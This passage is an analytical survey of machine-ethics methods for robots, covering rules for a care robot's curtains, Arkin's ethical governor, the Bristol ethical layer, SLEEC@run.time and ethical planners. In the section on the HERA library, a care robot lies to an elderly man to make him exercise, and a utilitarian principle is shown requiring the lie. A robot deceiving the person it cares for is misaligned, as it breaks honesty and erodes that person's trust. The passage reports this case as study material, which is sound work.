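ELSE open them
```

This chain gives the intended result in all four rows, but it omits the explanation to the user, which someone would have to restore. In the English rule, later defeaters override earlier ones, whereas a chain of tests stops at the first test that succeeds. Copying the defeaters in order ("if undressed, refuse; else if highly distressed, open") would therefore make the robot refuse a user who was both undressed and highly distressed. The chain above avoids this by testing for the opposite of each defeater in turn, first "dressed" and then "not highly distressed".

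The paper's general template is easy to misapply for this reason. It turns "when c₀ then a₀ unless c₁ in which case a₁" into "if c₀ then a₀, else if c₁ then a₁". If c₀ is the request and c₁ is "undressed", as the first version suggests, the robot opens the curtains at every request and never checks the exception. The template works in the curtain example only because c₀ means "dressed" and c₁ means "not highly distressed".

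### Measuring "dressed" and "highly distressed"

Even a clear rule needs values for the things it measures. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, with a value from 0 to 1. The user scores each kind of garment by how far it counts towards being dressed, and chooses a threshold, which is 0.8 in the paper's example. A dress scores 1, a robe 0.8, trousers or a skirt 0.5, a shirt 0.4 and socks 0.1. A shirt with trousers adds up to 0.9, so the user counts as dressed, but a shirt alone is not enough.

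These scores measure how much each garment contributes to being dressed, not the probability that the user is wearing it. Socks contribute almost nothing, even though a user in winter is more likely to be wearing them than a sundress. The scores also leave out the camera's uncertainty, which the robot has to handle separately.

Letting users choose the scores is better than hiding a cut-off in the camera software, because people differ in how much they mind being seen in a nightgown. The paper's algorithm adds up only distinct scores, so that three pairs of socks don't count three times, but this means a user who gave shirts and trousers the same score of 0.5 would count as undressed while wearing both. Another formula in the paper adds the highest score for each type of garment and would count the same user as dressed.

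Distress is harder to measure. The method takes the user's age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature, sorts each into three overlapping categories, and looks up a level of distress for every combination. Someone has to assign those levels for all 81 combinations. The program then averages the levels, weighting each one by how well its combination fits the readings, and produces a distress score between 0 and 1. In the worked example the score is 0.635, above the cut-off of 0.6, so the robot would open the curtains even though the user is undressed.

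These readings probably do not detect the relevant kind of distress. Fever and exertion also raise a person's temperature and pulse, and neither is a reason to expose someone to the street. The heart rate example also looks badly calibrated. For a 40-year-old, 90 to 153 beats per minute counts as medium, and only a pulse above 180 counts as fully high. About 180 is the highest rate usually expected at that age during hard exercise, so someone sitting upset on the edge of a bed would hardly ever reach it. The paper reports no test with real users.

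### Learning the rule from cases

Experts often find it easier to judge a case than to state a rule, so the GenEth system learned its principle from ethicists' judgements. It used inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that searches for logical rules that fit given examples and background knowledge. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) describes related systems for medical advice and for reminding older patients to take their medication. These systems learned a relation called "supersedes", which holds when one action is ethically preferable to another.

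For the curtains, the learner might receive three cases. The numbers below are invented, and each measures how much better, on one ethical feature, opening the curtains is than keeping them closed.

| Case | Privacy | Autonomy | Well-being | Experts prefer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dressed | 0 | +2 | 0 | Opening |
| Undressed, not distressed | −2 | +2 | 0 | Keeping closed |
| Undressed, highly distressed | −2 | +2 | +2 | Opening |

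A principle that fits all three judgements is:

```
A supersedes B if
  A is at least 2 better for well-being, or
  A is at least 2 better for privacy and no worse for well-being, or
  A is at least 2 better for autonomy and no worse for privacy
```

Unlike the handwritten rule, the learned rule can be applied to an action that nobody discussed. Suppose the user is undressed and calm, and the planner suggests turning on a lamp. This scores 2 points higher on privacy than opening the curtains and no worse on well-being, so it supersedes opening them. The handwritten curtain rule couldn't make this comparison because it doesn't mention lamps. Dyoub and colleagues add that inductive logic programming needs relatively few examples and produces rules that people can read and adjust, unlike the weights of a neural network.

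But a few examples usually fit more than one principle. Suppose the lamp is 1 better for autonomy than a plain refusal and equal on everything else. Under the principle above, neither option supersedes the other, because autonomy has to improve by at least 2. If the last line required an improvement of only 1, the principle would still fit all three cases, and the robot would prefer the lamp. Whether the user gets any light then depends on how the learning program chooses between principles that fit equally well. The experts could settle this by judging one more case, but only if someone notices that the existing cases leave it undecided.

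Engineers also lose some control over details. A preference between two actions contains no deadline or fallback, and the robot explains its refusal only if "refuse and explain" is one of the options. Much of the ethical judgement also goes into the scores, where someone decided that exposure lowers the privacy score by 2 points whether the window faces a garden or a bus stop. A daughter who objects to the distress exception could delete one clause from the SLEEC rule. With the learned principle, she would have to persuade the experts to change their judgement of the third case and rerun the learner, or edit the principle by hand and check that it still fits the other cases.

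For a dressing robot with a few dozen well-understood situations, handwritten rules seem the better choice. Learned principles are more useful when a robot has to compare many possible actions and experts agree on individual cases but can't explain their judgments.

### An exercise from China

Rules for a robot are harder to write from public regulation than from a request to open the curtains. In *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, 周 and 张 (2026) reported for the news agency Xinhua that on 2 December 2026 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced a consultation on a plan to write a mandatory national standard for the ethical design of humanoid robots. No draft of the standard existed yet. The ministry allowed 18 months to write it, and the robot makers UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot are taking part, according to El Comercio's *China lanzará ley para limitar el “acompañamiento emocional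 excesivo” de robots humanoides*.

One planned requirement is that users actively confirm intimate physical contact. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) specifies that they would have to do so in advance. This becomes a pair of rules almost directly:

```
when IntimateContactPlanned then AskConfirmation within 10 seconds

when ReadyToTouch and not contactConfirmed
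  then not StartContact within 5 seconds
```

If the robot repeats the ReadyToTouch event every few seconds, it keeps waiting until the user agrees. The standard would still have to define "intimate". A dressing robot touches its user repeatedly, and asking before each sleeve would soon become tiresome, so one confirmation probably needs to cover a whole task. The rule also needs a defeater for emergencies, because an unconscious user can't confirm.

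The plan would also limit "excessive emotional companionship", and here a rule writer has nothing to start from. The phrase contains no event, and no sensor reports when companionship has become excessive. An earlier Chinese text on chatbots and similar services offers one possible measure. The draft rules described in 星岛's *人工智能︱用户图自残须真人接管对话 网信办规范拟人化互动服务* (2025) require a service to suggest a break after more than two hours of continuous use. For a robot that checks the time every minute, this could become:

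```
when UsageCheck and continuousMinutes > 120
  then SuggestBreak within 1 minute
```

The robot can follow this rule, but time is a poor measure of what the regulators seem to be worried about. A lonely user who talks to the robot for 90 minutes four times a day never triggers the rule, while someone who spends one long afternoon playing cards with it does. The same draft rules require providers to step in when users show signs of excessive dependence, but that still requires a way to measure dependence.

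Another planned requirement is automatic protection in private settings. Xinhua's report lists it among the rules on data, so it probably concerns cameras and microphones more than curtains. It would still affect the curtain rule, because if the camera switches off when the user undresses, the robot can't see when they are dressed again, and the measure underDressed stays true until another sensor or the user corrects it.

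Even a robot's duty to identify itself as a robot depends on the wording. El Comercio describes a robot that reveals its identity when someone switches it on, which one rule with one trigger can cover. Xinhua's Chinese report calls for continuous reminders after that, so a rule writer would need a recurring event and would have to decide how often the robot should remind the person it cares for that it is a machine.

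China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued separate ethical guidelines for research and development on intelligent robots on 30 November. Under these guidelines, according to Global Times, developers must not make longer use or stronger emotional attachment an optimisation objective. No SLEEC rule can capture this requirement, because nothing triggers it while the robot is running. It applies to what developers reward during training. An ethics module that checks actions one at a time could approve every friendly remark of a robot that had learned to keep its user talking.

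## Modules that check actions before the robot carries them out

A rule affects a robot's behavior only if software checks the robot's planned actions against it. The oldest module built for this, Arkin's governor, mainly blocks actions. Later modules can also make the robot take actions its planner never proposed, which is much harder to get right.

### Arkin's governor

Ronald Arkin proposed his project to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received a three-year grant of $300,000, according to Communications of the ACM. He borrowed the word "governor" from the device that keeps a steam engine within safe bounds.

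As Dennis and Fisher describe it, the governor intercepts the signals from a weapon's controller and examines those that involve lethal force. Its inputs are the proposed action, the available information about the target and its surroundings, and a list of constraints. Some constraints are prohibitions, such as a ban on attacking a target near a cultural landmark, and these come mostly from the laws of war. Others are obligations, which come from the mission's rules of engagement. The governor approves force only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does.

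The governor checks its obligations only after the controller has proposed force, so an obligation works as a second condition for permission and never makes the robot fire. The name "obligation" is therefore slightly misleading. Without an order to attack, the robot does not fire, even where the laws of war would allow an attack.

If the action passes both tests, the governor searches for a combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release position that is likely to succeed and does as little collateral damage as possible. It discards any combination that would break a prohibition. If even the best remaining combination would do too much damage for the target's military importance, the governor tries a less powerful weapon, and if no weapons are left, the search fails. A home-care robot could search in the same way. When a half-dressed user asks for daylight, it might compare opening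 both curtains, opening one, and opening only the part above head height.

The governor either allows the action, possibly in a milder form, or refuses it and reports the refusal to the planner and the human operator. Communications of the ACM describes a second component, the responsibility advisor, which explains to the operator why the robot won't engage. The operator can override the refusal, but two people must then sign off, and military lawyers receive a message so they can review the decision. The operator can also stop an attack that the governor has approved.

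Arkin's group assumed that the robot identified its targets accurately, so their case studies tested only whether the governor drew the right conclusions from correct facts. Someone also has to decide how much damage is "too much" for a given target, and the search can't correct a bad decision. There is also no evidence from use in the field. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that he didn't know whether the Department of Defense would use his design, and that researchers usually get little or no feedback after handing in such a project.

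### The same layout in Parkinson's care

Parkinson's disease weakens patients' control over their facial muscles, so they may look bored or hostile without feeling either. This can damage their relationships with their caregivers. In *Ameliorating Patient-Caregiver Stigma in Early-Stage Parkinson’s Disease using Robot co-Mediators*, Arkin describes a planned five-year project to build a robot that would notice when the patient's and caregiver's perceived emotional states didn't match.

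In *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, Shim and Arkin adapted the governor to protect the dignity of both patient and caregiver. It takes their behaviour as input, including cues such as raised voices, and stays inactive until a rule calls for an intervention. It must then supply the intervention itself, because the robot hasn't proposed any action to veto.

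Its weak point is again the evidence, because a raised voice may mean anger or just that the patient is hard of hearing. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Robots could act as ethical mediators between patients and caregivers*, the researchers planned to improve the detection of emotions with physiological data and to make the robot's wording sound less accusatory. For the evaluation described in *Intervening Ethical Governor* (Shim, Arkin and Pettinati, 2017), they programmed a humanoid robot to intervene in staged situations, filmed it, and showed the videos to people aged 60 or older in interviews. These people could say whether an intervention seemed appropriate, but their answers can't show whether such a robot would improve a real relationship or whether a patient and caregiver would tolerate it for long.

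### The ethical layer

Arkin's governor tests an action against rules about the present situation, whereas the ethical layer from Bristol predicts each action's consequences. *An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) divides this layer into four modules. The generation module lists candidate actions, the prediction module works out their consequences, the evaluation module scores those consequences, and the interpretation module explains the choice to people. The layer can then forbid an action or force the robot to carry one out. Vanderelst and Winfield built all the modules except the interpretation module.

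Vanderelst and Winfield tested the layer with the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction. Under these laws, a robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow a human to come to harm. It must obey orders unless this conflicts with the first law, and it must protect itself unless this conflicts with the other two. The researchers wanted a familiar set of rules with a clear order of priority, but they didn't think these laws were suitable for real products.

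The tests used two small humanoid Nao robots in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. A blue Nao carried the ethical layer and a red one stood in for a human. Two small tables marked positions A and B, and the experimenters could declare either dangerous. Overhead cameras tracked both robots. The blue robot could walk at about 8 centimetres per second and the red one at only about 3, which gave the blue robot time to intercept it.

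About once a second, the layer inferred from the direction of the stand-in's gaze which table it was heading for, and assumed that it would walk there in a straight line. It then considered up to five destinations for the blue robot, namely the two tables and three points along the stand-in's predicted path. For each destination it simulated both walks, assuming that the robots would stop if they came within half a metre of each other. Finally it scored where each robot would end up:

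```
q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (d − 0.25)))
```

Here d is the final distance from the dangerous table in metres. A robot that reaches the table scores about 0.08, one that stops half a metre away scores 0.92, and greater distances add almost nothing. If nobody had given an order and the stand-in was safe, the layer added the two robots' scores. Otherwise it counted only the stand-in's score. When the scores of the best and worst destinations differed by more than 0.2, the layer sent the blue robot to the best one.

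The blue robot began every experiment with B as its goal.

| Stand-in | Order to the blue robot | Dangerous table | What the blue robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | None | B | Went to A |
| Stands still | "Go to B" | B | Went to B |
| Walks towards A | None | A | Stopped the stand-in, then went to B |
| Walks towards A | "Go to B" | A | Stopped the stand-in, then went to B |
| Walks towards A | "Go to B" | B | Went straight to B |

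The results match Asimov's order of priority, but the second row doesn't show that the layer enforces obedience. Once someone has given an order, only the stand-in's score counts, and a stand-in that doesn't move gets the same score whatever the blue robot does. All the destinations therefore tie, and the layer doesn't intervene. The robot obeyed because its ordinary controller had accepted the order. If the controller had ignored it, the scores would not have made the robot go to B.

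Vanderelst and Winfield then added a second stand-in and sent the two towards different dangerous tables. They thought it reasonable to save whoever was closer to danger first and then try to save the other. The robot instead went to the slower one, which was further from danger. They hadn't foreseen this, but it follows from the scoring. Suppose the robot could stop the slow stand-in 1 metre from danger, or the fast one only 30 centimetres from it, and the layer predicts that the other will reach its table. Stopping the slow one scores about 1.00 + 0.08 = 1.08, and stopping the fast one scores 0.62 + 0.08 = 0.70. A plan to stop one and then the other might have saved both, but the layer scored only one destination at a time.

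Vanderelst and Winfield concluded that engineers should formally verify such modules. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield had already begun doing this for the earlier Bristol layer. The scoring rule is easy to misuse, and in later experiments researchers altered it to make robots competitive or aggressive.

### How good the simulation has to be

In these experiments, the robot standing in for a person behaved exactly as the layer expected. It was programmed to turn its head towards its goal, move there in a straight line, and stop when the other robot came close. But a person may look at a photograph on the wall while crossing the room, and would probably step around a small robot in the way rather than stop.

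The layer generated points along the path only if the stand-in was moving at 5 centimetres per second or more. The stand-in's reported top speed was 3 centimetres per second, so one of the published figures is presumably a mistake. But in a home, a speed threshold set too high could remove every option for helping a frail person who shuffles towards the stairs.

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, developed the layer further and listed their assumptions about the human, including that the human doesn't know which objects are dangerous. A robot built on this assumption would try to stop a carer who was walking up to a hot stove to turn it off.

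A more detailed model of human behaviour would help but take longer to run, and the layer has to finish several simulations while the person is still walking. Vanderelst and Winfield suggest that models for a specific setting, such as a factory hall, may be good enough. They also mention a method that needs less computation, in which the robot looks up the usual outcome of an action in a stored table. A table works only for situations that someone has entered or the robot has learned, whereas a simulation can cover new ones. For a robot that reminds a patient to take medicine, they propose that a health worker or a database supply the expected benefit and harm. This is sensible, but people then make the difficult prediction and the layer only compares the results.

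### Blocking an action and requiring one

In the third experiment, the blue robot was on its way to B while the stand-in headed for danger at A. A module that could only veto actions could have stopped the blue robot from going to B, but the stand-in would still have reached A. Bremner and colleagues make this point about Asimov's first law, whose clause about inaction requires the robot to start an action.

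If a home-care user falls while undressing and nobody has asked the robot for anything, the planner proposes no action, so the governor has nothing to check. An engineer could write a rule that forbids doing nothing while a person is on the floor. The planner itself would then have to propose calling the support team. It can propose this only if someone has already made that action available for this purpose.

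The first Bristol layer avoided the problem by having the controller propose every possible destination in the arena. Bremner and colleagues object that this works only in a very simple setting, and that changing the controller gives up the advantage of a layer that engineers can test separately. Their layer starts with the controller's proposals. If the human would end up too close to danger under all of them, a planner inside the layer adds three destinations: the earliest point on the human's path that the robot can reach in time, and two points further along.

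Their layer also now compares the options by one law at a time, in order of priority, instead of adding up scores. Two further rules break ties. If the human is still far from danger, the robot prefers the point where it can wait longest, because this leaves a margin for errors in the prediction. If the human is close to danger, the robot prefers the shortest walk, because it may fall over on the way.

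The inner planner works because its designers knew what the emergency would be and how to end it. They acknowledge that the method doesn't generalise well. A module that has to require actions in a home would need similar knowledge about falls, fires, missed medication and anything else its rules cover. It would then contain a good deal of planning, whereas governors were attractive because they were small and only checked actions.

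Requiring the wrong action can also do more damage than blocking the right one. A governor that wrongly blocks the robot from opening the curtains leaves the room dark, whereas a module that wrongly sends the robot for help might make it let go of a user who is leaning on it.

### SLEEC@run.time

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, published in April 2026, describes a module that uses SLEEC rules to require actions. The system, SLEEC@run.time, adds a loop around the robot that monitors the situation, analyses it, plans a response and executes it. Engineers have long used such loops in software that adjusts itself while running.

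The monitor turns sensor readings into the conditions used in the rules. For example, a reading of 27 °C becomes "the room is too warm", because the designers set the limit at 26. Whenever a condition changes, the enforcer, which handles both analysis and planning, sends the change to a server that runs the rules as an abstract state machine, a formal model that moves from one state to the next by applying all the updates whose conditions hold. The server returns a list of obligations, such as "alert the nurse". The executor translates these into tasks, and the robot's own software carries them out before anything it had already planned. To avoid accidents like the one with the leaning user, the robot must first reach a stable state in which it can safely switch tasks.

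The server runs the formal model directly, so nobody has to translate the rules into program code, which removes one source of mistakes. Engineers can also upload a new version of the rules while the robot is working. This comes close to a fully pluggable module, although a rule about a new fact or action also needs new code in the monitor or the executor.

The designers wrote nine rules for a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre, where patients with diabetes follow a strict diet and a training programme. A smartwatch sends the robot each patient's heart rate, activity and glucose trend. If a patient asks for food between meals, the robot explains why they can't eat yet. If the patient's glucose is low, it brings an approved snack instead and tells the nurse. The robot shares training or medical data on request, unless the patient hasn't consented or the person asking has no right to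 see it. Three of the rules cover the start of a training session, when a patient may want the door closed for privacy even though the room is too warm.

In the main test, the module returned the expected obligations in all 750 cases, which used random values for the conditions. The expected answers came from the rules themselves, so the result shows that the software follows the rules, but not that the rules are good. A TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, replaced the humanoid and supplied simulated conditions instead of real sensor readings.

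With the module running on a separate workstation, an obligation arrived on average 76.1 milliseconds, and at most 104 milliseconds, after the conditions changed. Evaluating the rules took less than 2 milliseconds of this. Evaluation time grows roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but it was still under 300 milliseconds with around 300 clauses, and published SLEEC rule sets are much smaller. This is fast enough for a conversation or an exercise session. But the measurement begins after the robot has established the facts, and working out from a camera image that a patient is in pain may take much longer.

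Four experts reviewed the rules in interviews and found them generally correct. They proposed several changes, including a new rule for patients who complain of being tired. They disagreed about whether refusing to share data without consent protects a patient's autonomy or simply follows the law. All four were academics in fields related to computer science who had published on SLEEC rules, and no nurse, physiotherapist or patient took part. The interviews were therefore a good check on how the rules were written, but a weaker check on whether they fit what happens in a rehabilitation centre.

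The designers also tried the system with a single rule, S2, on ARI, a humanoid robot made by PAL Robotics. ARI displayed an exercise and, when the conditions called for it, asked the user whether to rest, stop or continue. S2 contains a time limit, but the prototype didn't yet handle time limits.

### Rule S2 and the nurse

S2 applies during training. In slightly shortened form, it reads:

```
when the patient is not exercising, show the next exercise after 1 minute
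  unless they did too few repetitions,
    in which case encourage them
  unless they have already had encouragement,
    in which case ask them on the screen how to go on
  unless the exercises have caused a physical problem,
    in which case suspend the session and alert the nurse
```

In the formal model, each exception applies only if all the earlier conditions are also true. A physical problem therefore does not always bring the nurse, even though the last exception overrides the others. The table shows what the robot does for a patient who has stopped exercising.

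| Too few repetitions? | Already encouraged? | Physical problem? | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Yes | Shows the next exercise after a minute |
| Yes | No | Yes | Encourages the patient |
| Yes | Yes | No | Asks how to go on |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Suspends the session and alerts the nurse |

In the second row, the robot urges on someone who has just hurt themselves. The designers chose this order deliberately so that the robot would react in proportion, avoid unnecessary interruptions, and distinguish a patient who lacks motivation from one with a physical problem. But the rule already has a separate condition for physical problems. If the robot can't detect them reliably, encouragement is a poor way to check for them, because a determined patient may carry on with an injured knee.

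The first row is harder to defend. A patient who finishes every repetition but strains a muscle on the last one gets another exercise, and the designers' reason for trying encouragement first doesn't apply here. The expected answers in the 750 tests came from the same rules, so "show the next exercise" would pass a test with these conditions.

The curtain rule doesn't have this problem when the server reads it the same way. Its second exception, for a highly distressed user, matters only if the user is undressed, so it makes sense to check for distress only then. A physical problem, by contrast, matters however many repetitions the patient has done.

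The designers reply that the robot's main mission logic, not the SLEEC rules, should handle severe physical problems. This has some merit, because an emergency response shouldn't depend on a wireless connection to a separate computer, and an ethics module doesn't have to contain every safety function.

This defence of S2 is incomplete, though. Someone still has to decide where "severe" begins, and the robot will treat everyone below that threshold as the table specifies. The module may also override the mission logic, because its tasks take precedence over those the robot had already planned. An order to encourage the patient could displace a planned call to the nurse unless emergencies are exempt, and the published design mentions no such exemption. A hospital that moved the rules to another robot would have to check that the new robot's mission logic covered the same emergencies, and it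 couldn't find this out from the rules.

Rewriting S2 would be simpler:

```
when the exercises have caused a physical problem,
  suspend the session and alert the nurse

when the patient is not exercising and has no physical problem,
  show the next exercise after 1 minute
    unless they did too few repetitions,
      in which case encourage them
    unless they have already had encouragement,
      in which case ask them on the screen how to go on
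```

The second rule has to mention the physical problem because the server runs all the rules at once. Otherwise the robot would encourage the patient and call the nurse at the same time.

The rule for mealtimes has a similar problem. Under its last exception, the robot alerts the nurse when a patient is at risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but as written, the exception applies only to patients in REM sleep, the phase with the most vivid dreams. If the patient is in another phase of sleep, the robot tries to wake them gently and alerts the nurse only if they are not awake within five minutes.

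### Harm that builds up

A module may evaluate each action correctly and still fail to account for their combined effect. The Bristol layer chose the best single destination, when going to two in sequence might have saved both of the robots standing in for humans. The robot that refuses twenty times in a day to adjust the curtains has a similar problem over a longer period.

*Mechanical Conscience*, from May 2026, proposes to measure such effects with a running total. Each norm gets a score φ, which is zero or positive while the robot satisfies the norm and negative when it doesn't. The deviation at time t adds up the violations, each with a weight α for the importance of the norm, and a quantity called "mechanical guilt" adds up the deviations over time:

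```
D_t = sum over all norms of  α × max(0, −φ)
G_T = sum from t = 0 to T of  γ^t × D_t
```

The discount factor γ is greater than 0 and at most 1. A separate formula corrects the robot's actions by selecting the action closest to the planner's proposal after adding a penalty for deviation, so small violations lead to small corrections.

The total is useful when a robot breaks a norm slightly and often, for instance by always speaking a little too loudly at night. It doesn't help in the curtains example, because if every refusal satisfies every norm, every deviation is zero and the total is still zero after twenty refusals. Catching this would require adding a norm about the history, such as "refuse no more than three times a day".

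The discount also makes the total less sensitive the longer the robot runs. With γ = 0.9, a violation at step 20 counts only about 12% as much as the same violation at the start. Setting γ to 1 avoids this. The formula that corrects actions uses only the current deviation, while a longer-range version accounts for future deviations. Neither takes the accumulated guilt as an input, so the total can alert a human overseer but doesn't by itself make the robot more careful after earlier violations.

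The penalty may also reduce a violation without removing it. Suppose the planner proposes a value of 1 where the norm allows at most 0, and the penalty equals the size of the violation. Minimising (u − 1)² + u then gives u = 0.5, which still breaks the norm. The penalty would have to be at least twice as large to remove the violation completely. The formula also requires numerical actions, such as speeds or volumes, because there is no obvious distance between opening the curtains and switching on a lamp.

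The evidence so far comes from small simulations. In the largest, which had 200 runs, four agents crossed a shared space to reach their own goals. Without regulation, they were too close to each other 18.7% of the time. Norms for individual agents reduced this only to 17.9%. Adding norms for pairs of agents reduced it to 3.1%, and adding a norm against deadlock reduced it further to 2.4%. The share of completed tasks fell from 96.4% to 91.5%. This is good evidence that a module needs rules about how agents affect each other. It is weak evidence about harm that builds up over time, because two agents that get too close break the distance rule immediately. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested the method on physical robots or compared it with ethical governors.

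For a dressing robot, a simple counter may do as well. If the robot keeps a measure of how often it has refused that day, an ordinary SLEEC rule can use it:

```
when OpenCurtainRequest and underDressed and refusalsToday > 3
  then CallSupport within 10 minutes
```

A support team member could then find out why the user keeps asking. The counter works only for kinds of build-up that someone anticipated, but the norms in the running total have the same limit.

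## Planners that take an ethical theory as an input

A module that checks actions one at a time can miss harm that shows up only in the whole plan, as when a robot opens the curtains and then helps the user undress. Several research groups have built programs that evaluate whole plans, and some also search for an acceptable plan. These programs take the task and the ethical theory as separate inputs, so an engineer can change one and keep the other.

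### One plan under several principles

Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, start from an ordinary planning model with facts that can change, actions with conditions and effects, an initial state and a goal. They add events that happen by themselves at set times. They also give each action and fact a number, which is negative if the action or fact is morally bad, zero if it is neutral and positive if it is good. An action's number needn't match the numbers of its effects, because under some theories an act can be good or bad in itself.

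The test cases are two versions of the trolley problem. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one. In the other, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a big man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Each death counts −1 and each survivor +1. Pulling a lever counts 0, and pushing someone counts −1.

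| Principle | What the checker needs to know | "Pull" | "Push" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | The value of each action | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Utilitarianism | The value of every final state the agent could reach | Permitted | Permitted |
| Do no harm | Which bad facts would be absent without some of the plan's actions | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Asimov's first law | Which bad facts any other plan would avoid | Forbidden | Forbidden |
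| Double effect | The value of the actions, the goal, which effects are means to it, and the total value of the effects | Permitted | Forbidden |

The principle of double effect allows harm as a side effect of doing good but not as a goal or a means. The utilitarian principle forbids doing nothing, while "do no harm" permits it. Asimov's law permits no plan in either version, because every plan results in the death of someone another plan would have saved.

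The "do no harm" test tries deleting every possible combination of actions from the plan and checks the outcome each time. Suppose an undressed user is visible if either the left or the right curtain is open, and the robot opens both. Deleting either action alone leaves the user visible, so a test that deleted actions one at a time would not attribute the harm to either. Deleting both keeps the user out of view, so the plan fails the test.

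Judging the whole plan can also allow an unpleasant step that leads to a later benefit. A utilitarian check of each action might stop a robot from waking a user to take their medicine on time, whereas a check of the plan includes the benefit of the medicine. But the principles that concern consequences are applied only to the final state. If the robot opens the curtains, helps the user undress and closes the curtains again, the plan passes because nobody is exposed at the end. To rule this plan out, the model must include a fact such as "the user has been exposed", which stays true after the curtains close. Lindner and colleagues leave adding such facts to whoever writes the model.

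*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes an earlier software library that judges single actions in a similar way. In one example, a care robot tells an elderly man, Mr. Smith, that it will end up in the junkyard if he doesn't exercise. This is a lie, but he believes it, exercises and becomes healthy. The model assigns −1 to his false belief and +5 to his health. The utilitarian principle requires the robot to lie. The principle of double effect forbids the lie because the false belief is the means to his health. The Pareto principle rules out an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. It permits both lying and not lying, because lying is better for his health but worse for his beliefs.

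The HERA team wanted to give robots several ethical principles. An action that satisfies all of them may be acceptable to more people, and when the principles conflict, the robot can pause and ask someone. This seems right for Mr. Smith's exercises, but a robot can't stop to ask while someone is falling.

A planner can also use the principles to find plans. In *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022) rewrite the planning model so that an ordinary planner returns only permissible plans. For deontology, they remove the bad actions. For "do no harm", they add a marker that records whether the plan produced a bad fact, and change the goal so that no such fact may remain at the end. For utilitarianism, they have the planner try states in order of value, starting with the most valuable, until it finds one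 it can reach. If that state doesn't include the original goal, no plan is permissible.

The 2022 definition of "do no harm" differs slightly from the 2019 one. Under the 2022 definition, a plan causes a bad fact if any of its actions had that fact as an effect. Suppose the curtains are already open, the user is undressed, and the robot sends the "open" signal again. The robot has caused the exposure under the 2022 definition. Under the 2019 definition it hasn't, because the user would have been visible anyway. Two suppliers' "do no harm" modules could therefore give different verdicts on this robot.

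Krarup and colleagues also tested whether people understand the principles. They recruited 300 participants online and analysed the answers of 245, excluding those who finished too quickly or too slowly. Each participant read a robot's verdict on the lever case, with a reason based on one principle, and then predicted its verdict on the footbridge case. Those who read the utilitarian reason thought it more likely that the robot would approve of pushing the man. Adding an explanation of the alternative made no significant difference. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single famous dilemma, and a full day of household plans would be much harder to predict.

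### Maximising the task within a moral limit

A fixed plan is of limited use when the user may change their mind or the curtain motor may jam. Planners often handle this uncertainty with a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. Solving it produces a policy, which gives an action for every state. The value of a policy is the total reward the robot can expect from following it, usually with later rewards counting less.

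Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021), keep this model for the task and put the ethics in a separate constraint:

```
maximise    V(π)
subject to  ρ(π)
```

Here π is the policy, V is its value for the task, and ρ is a moral principle, which is true or false of the whole policy. They kept ethics out of the reward because a small change to a reward can have large and unexpected effects on behaviour. They also avoided logic-based methods, such as the answer set programming that Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia used to model moral reasoning in 2015, because they thought logics become too hard to use as systems grow more complex.

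To solve the problem, the planner works with a quantity μ(s, a), the expected number of times the robot will take action a in state s, with later times counting less. The team wrote three constraints in terms of it, each a simplified version of a moral theory:

```
Forbidden states:  T(s, a, f) × μ(s, a) = 0
                   for every s, a and forbidden state f

Duties:            sum over s, a and s' of
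                   μ(s, a) × T(s, a, s') × penalty(s')  ≤  τ

Exemplars:         μ(s, a) = 0
                   unless an exemplar took action a in state s
```

T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The first constraint represents divine command theory, in which a deity's commands determine what is right. If "undressed with the curtains open" is a forbidden state, the robot may never take an action that could lead to it.

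The second follows the philosopher W. D. Ross, who thought that people have several duties and that one can outweigh another. Here penalty(s′) is the total penalty for the duties the robot neglects in state s′, and τ is the tolerance. If exposing the user carries a penalty of 10 and the tolerance is 0.5, the robot may accept about a 5% chance of one exposure, ignoring the discount for later events.

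The third represents virtue ethics by imitation. A good carer demonstrates the task, and in each state the robot may do only what the carer did in that state. The demonstrations therefore have to cover every state the robot might reach. If the carer never dealt with a jammed curtain motor, the robot has no permitted action when the motor jams.

All three constraints are linear in μ, so a standard linear program can find the best policy that satisfies them. The team tested them in a simulated city, where a self-driving car chose its route and speed. It could drive 10 miles per hour below the limit, at the limit or 10 above. Heavy pedestrian traffic appeared 20% of the time. The value of the task depended on travel time. The table gives what the researchers call the price of morality, which is the loss of value compared with a car that has no ethical constraint.

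| Constraint | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never speed | 14.6% | 15.3% | 20.1% |
| Never speed, and slow down in heavy traffic | 21.1% | 22.4% | 27.9% |
| Duties, low tolerance | 16.1% | 16.5% | 24.3% |
| Duties, high tolerance | 7.9% | 7.2% | 18.9% |
| Cautious exemplars | 21.1% | 22.4% | 27.9% |
| Cautious exemplars who also avoid highways and crowded places | 40.9% | 94.4% | 30.3% |

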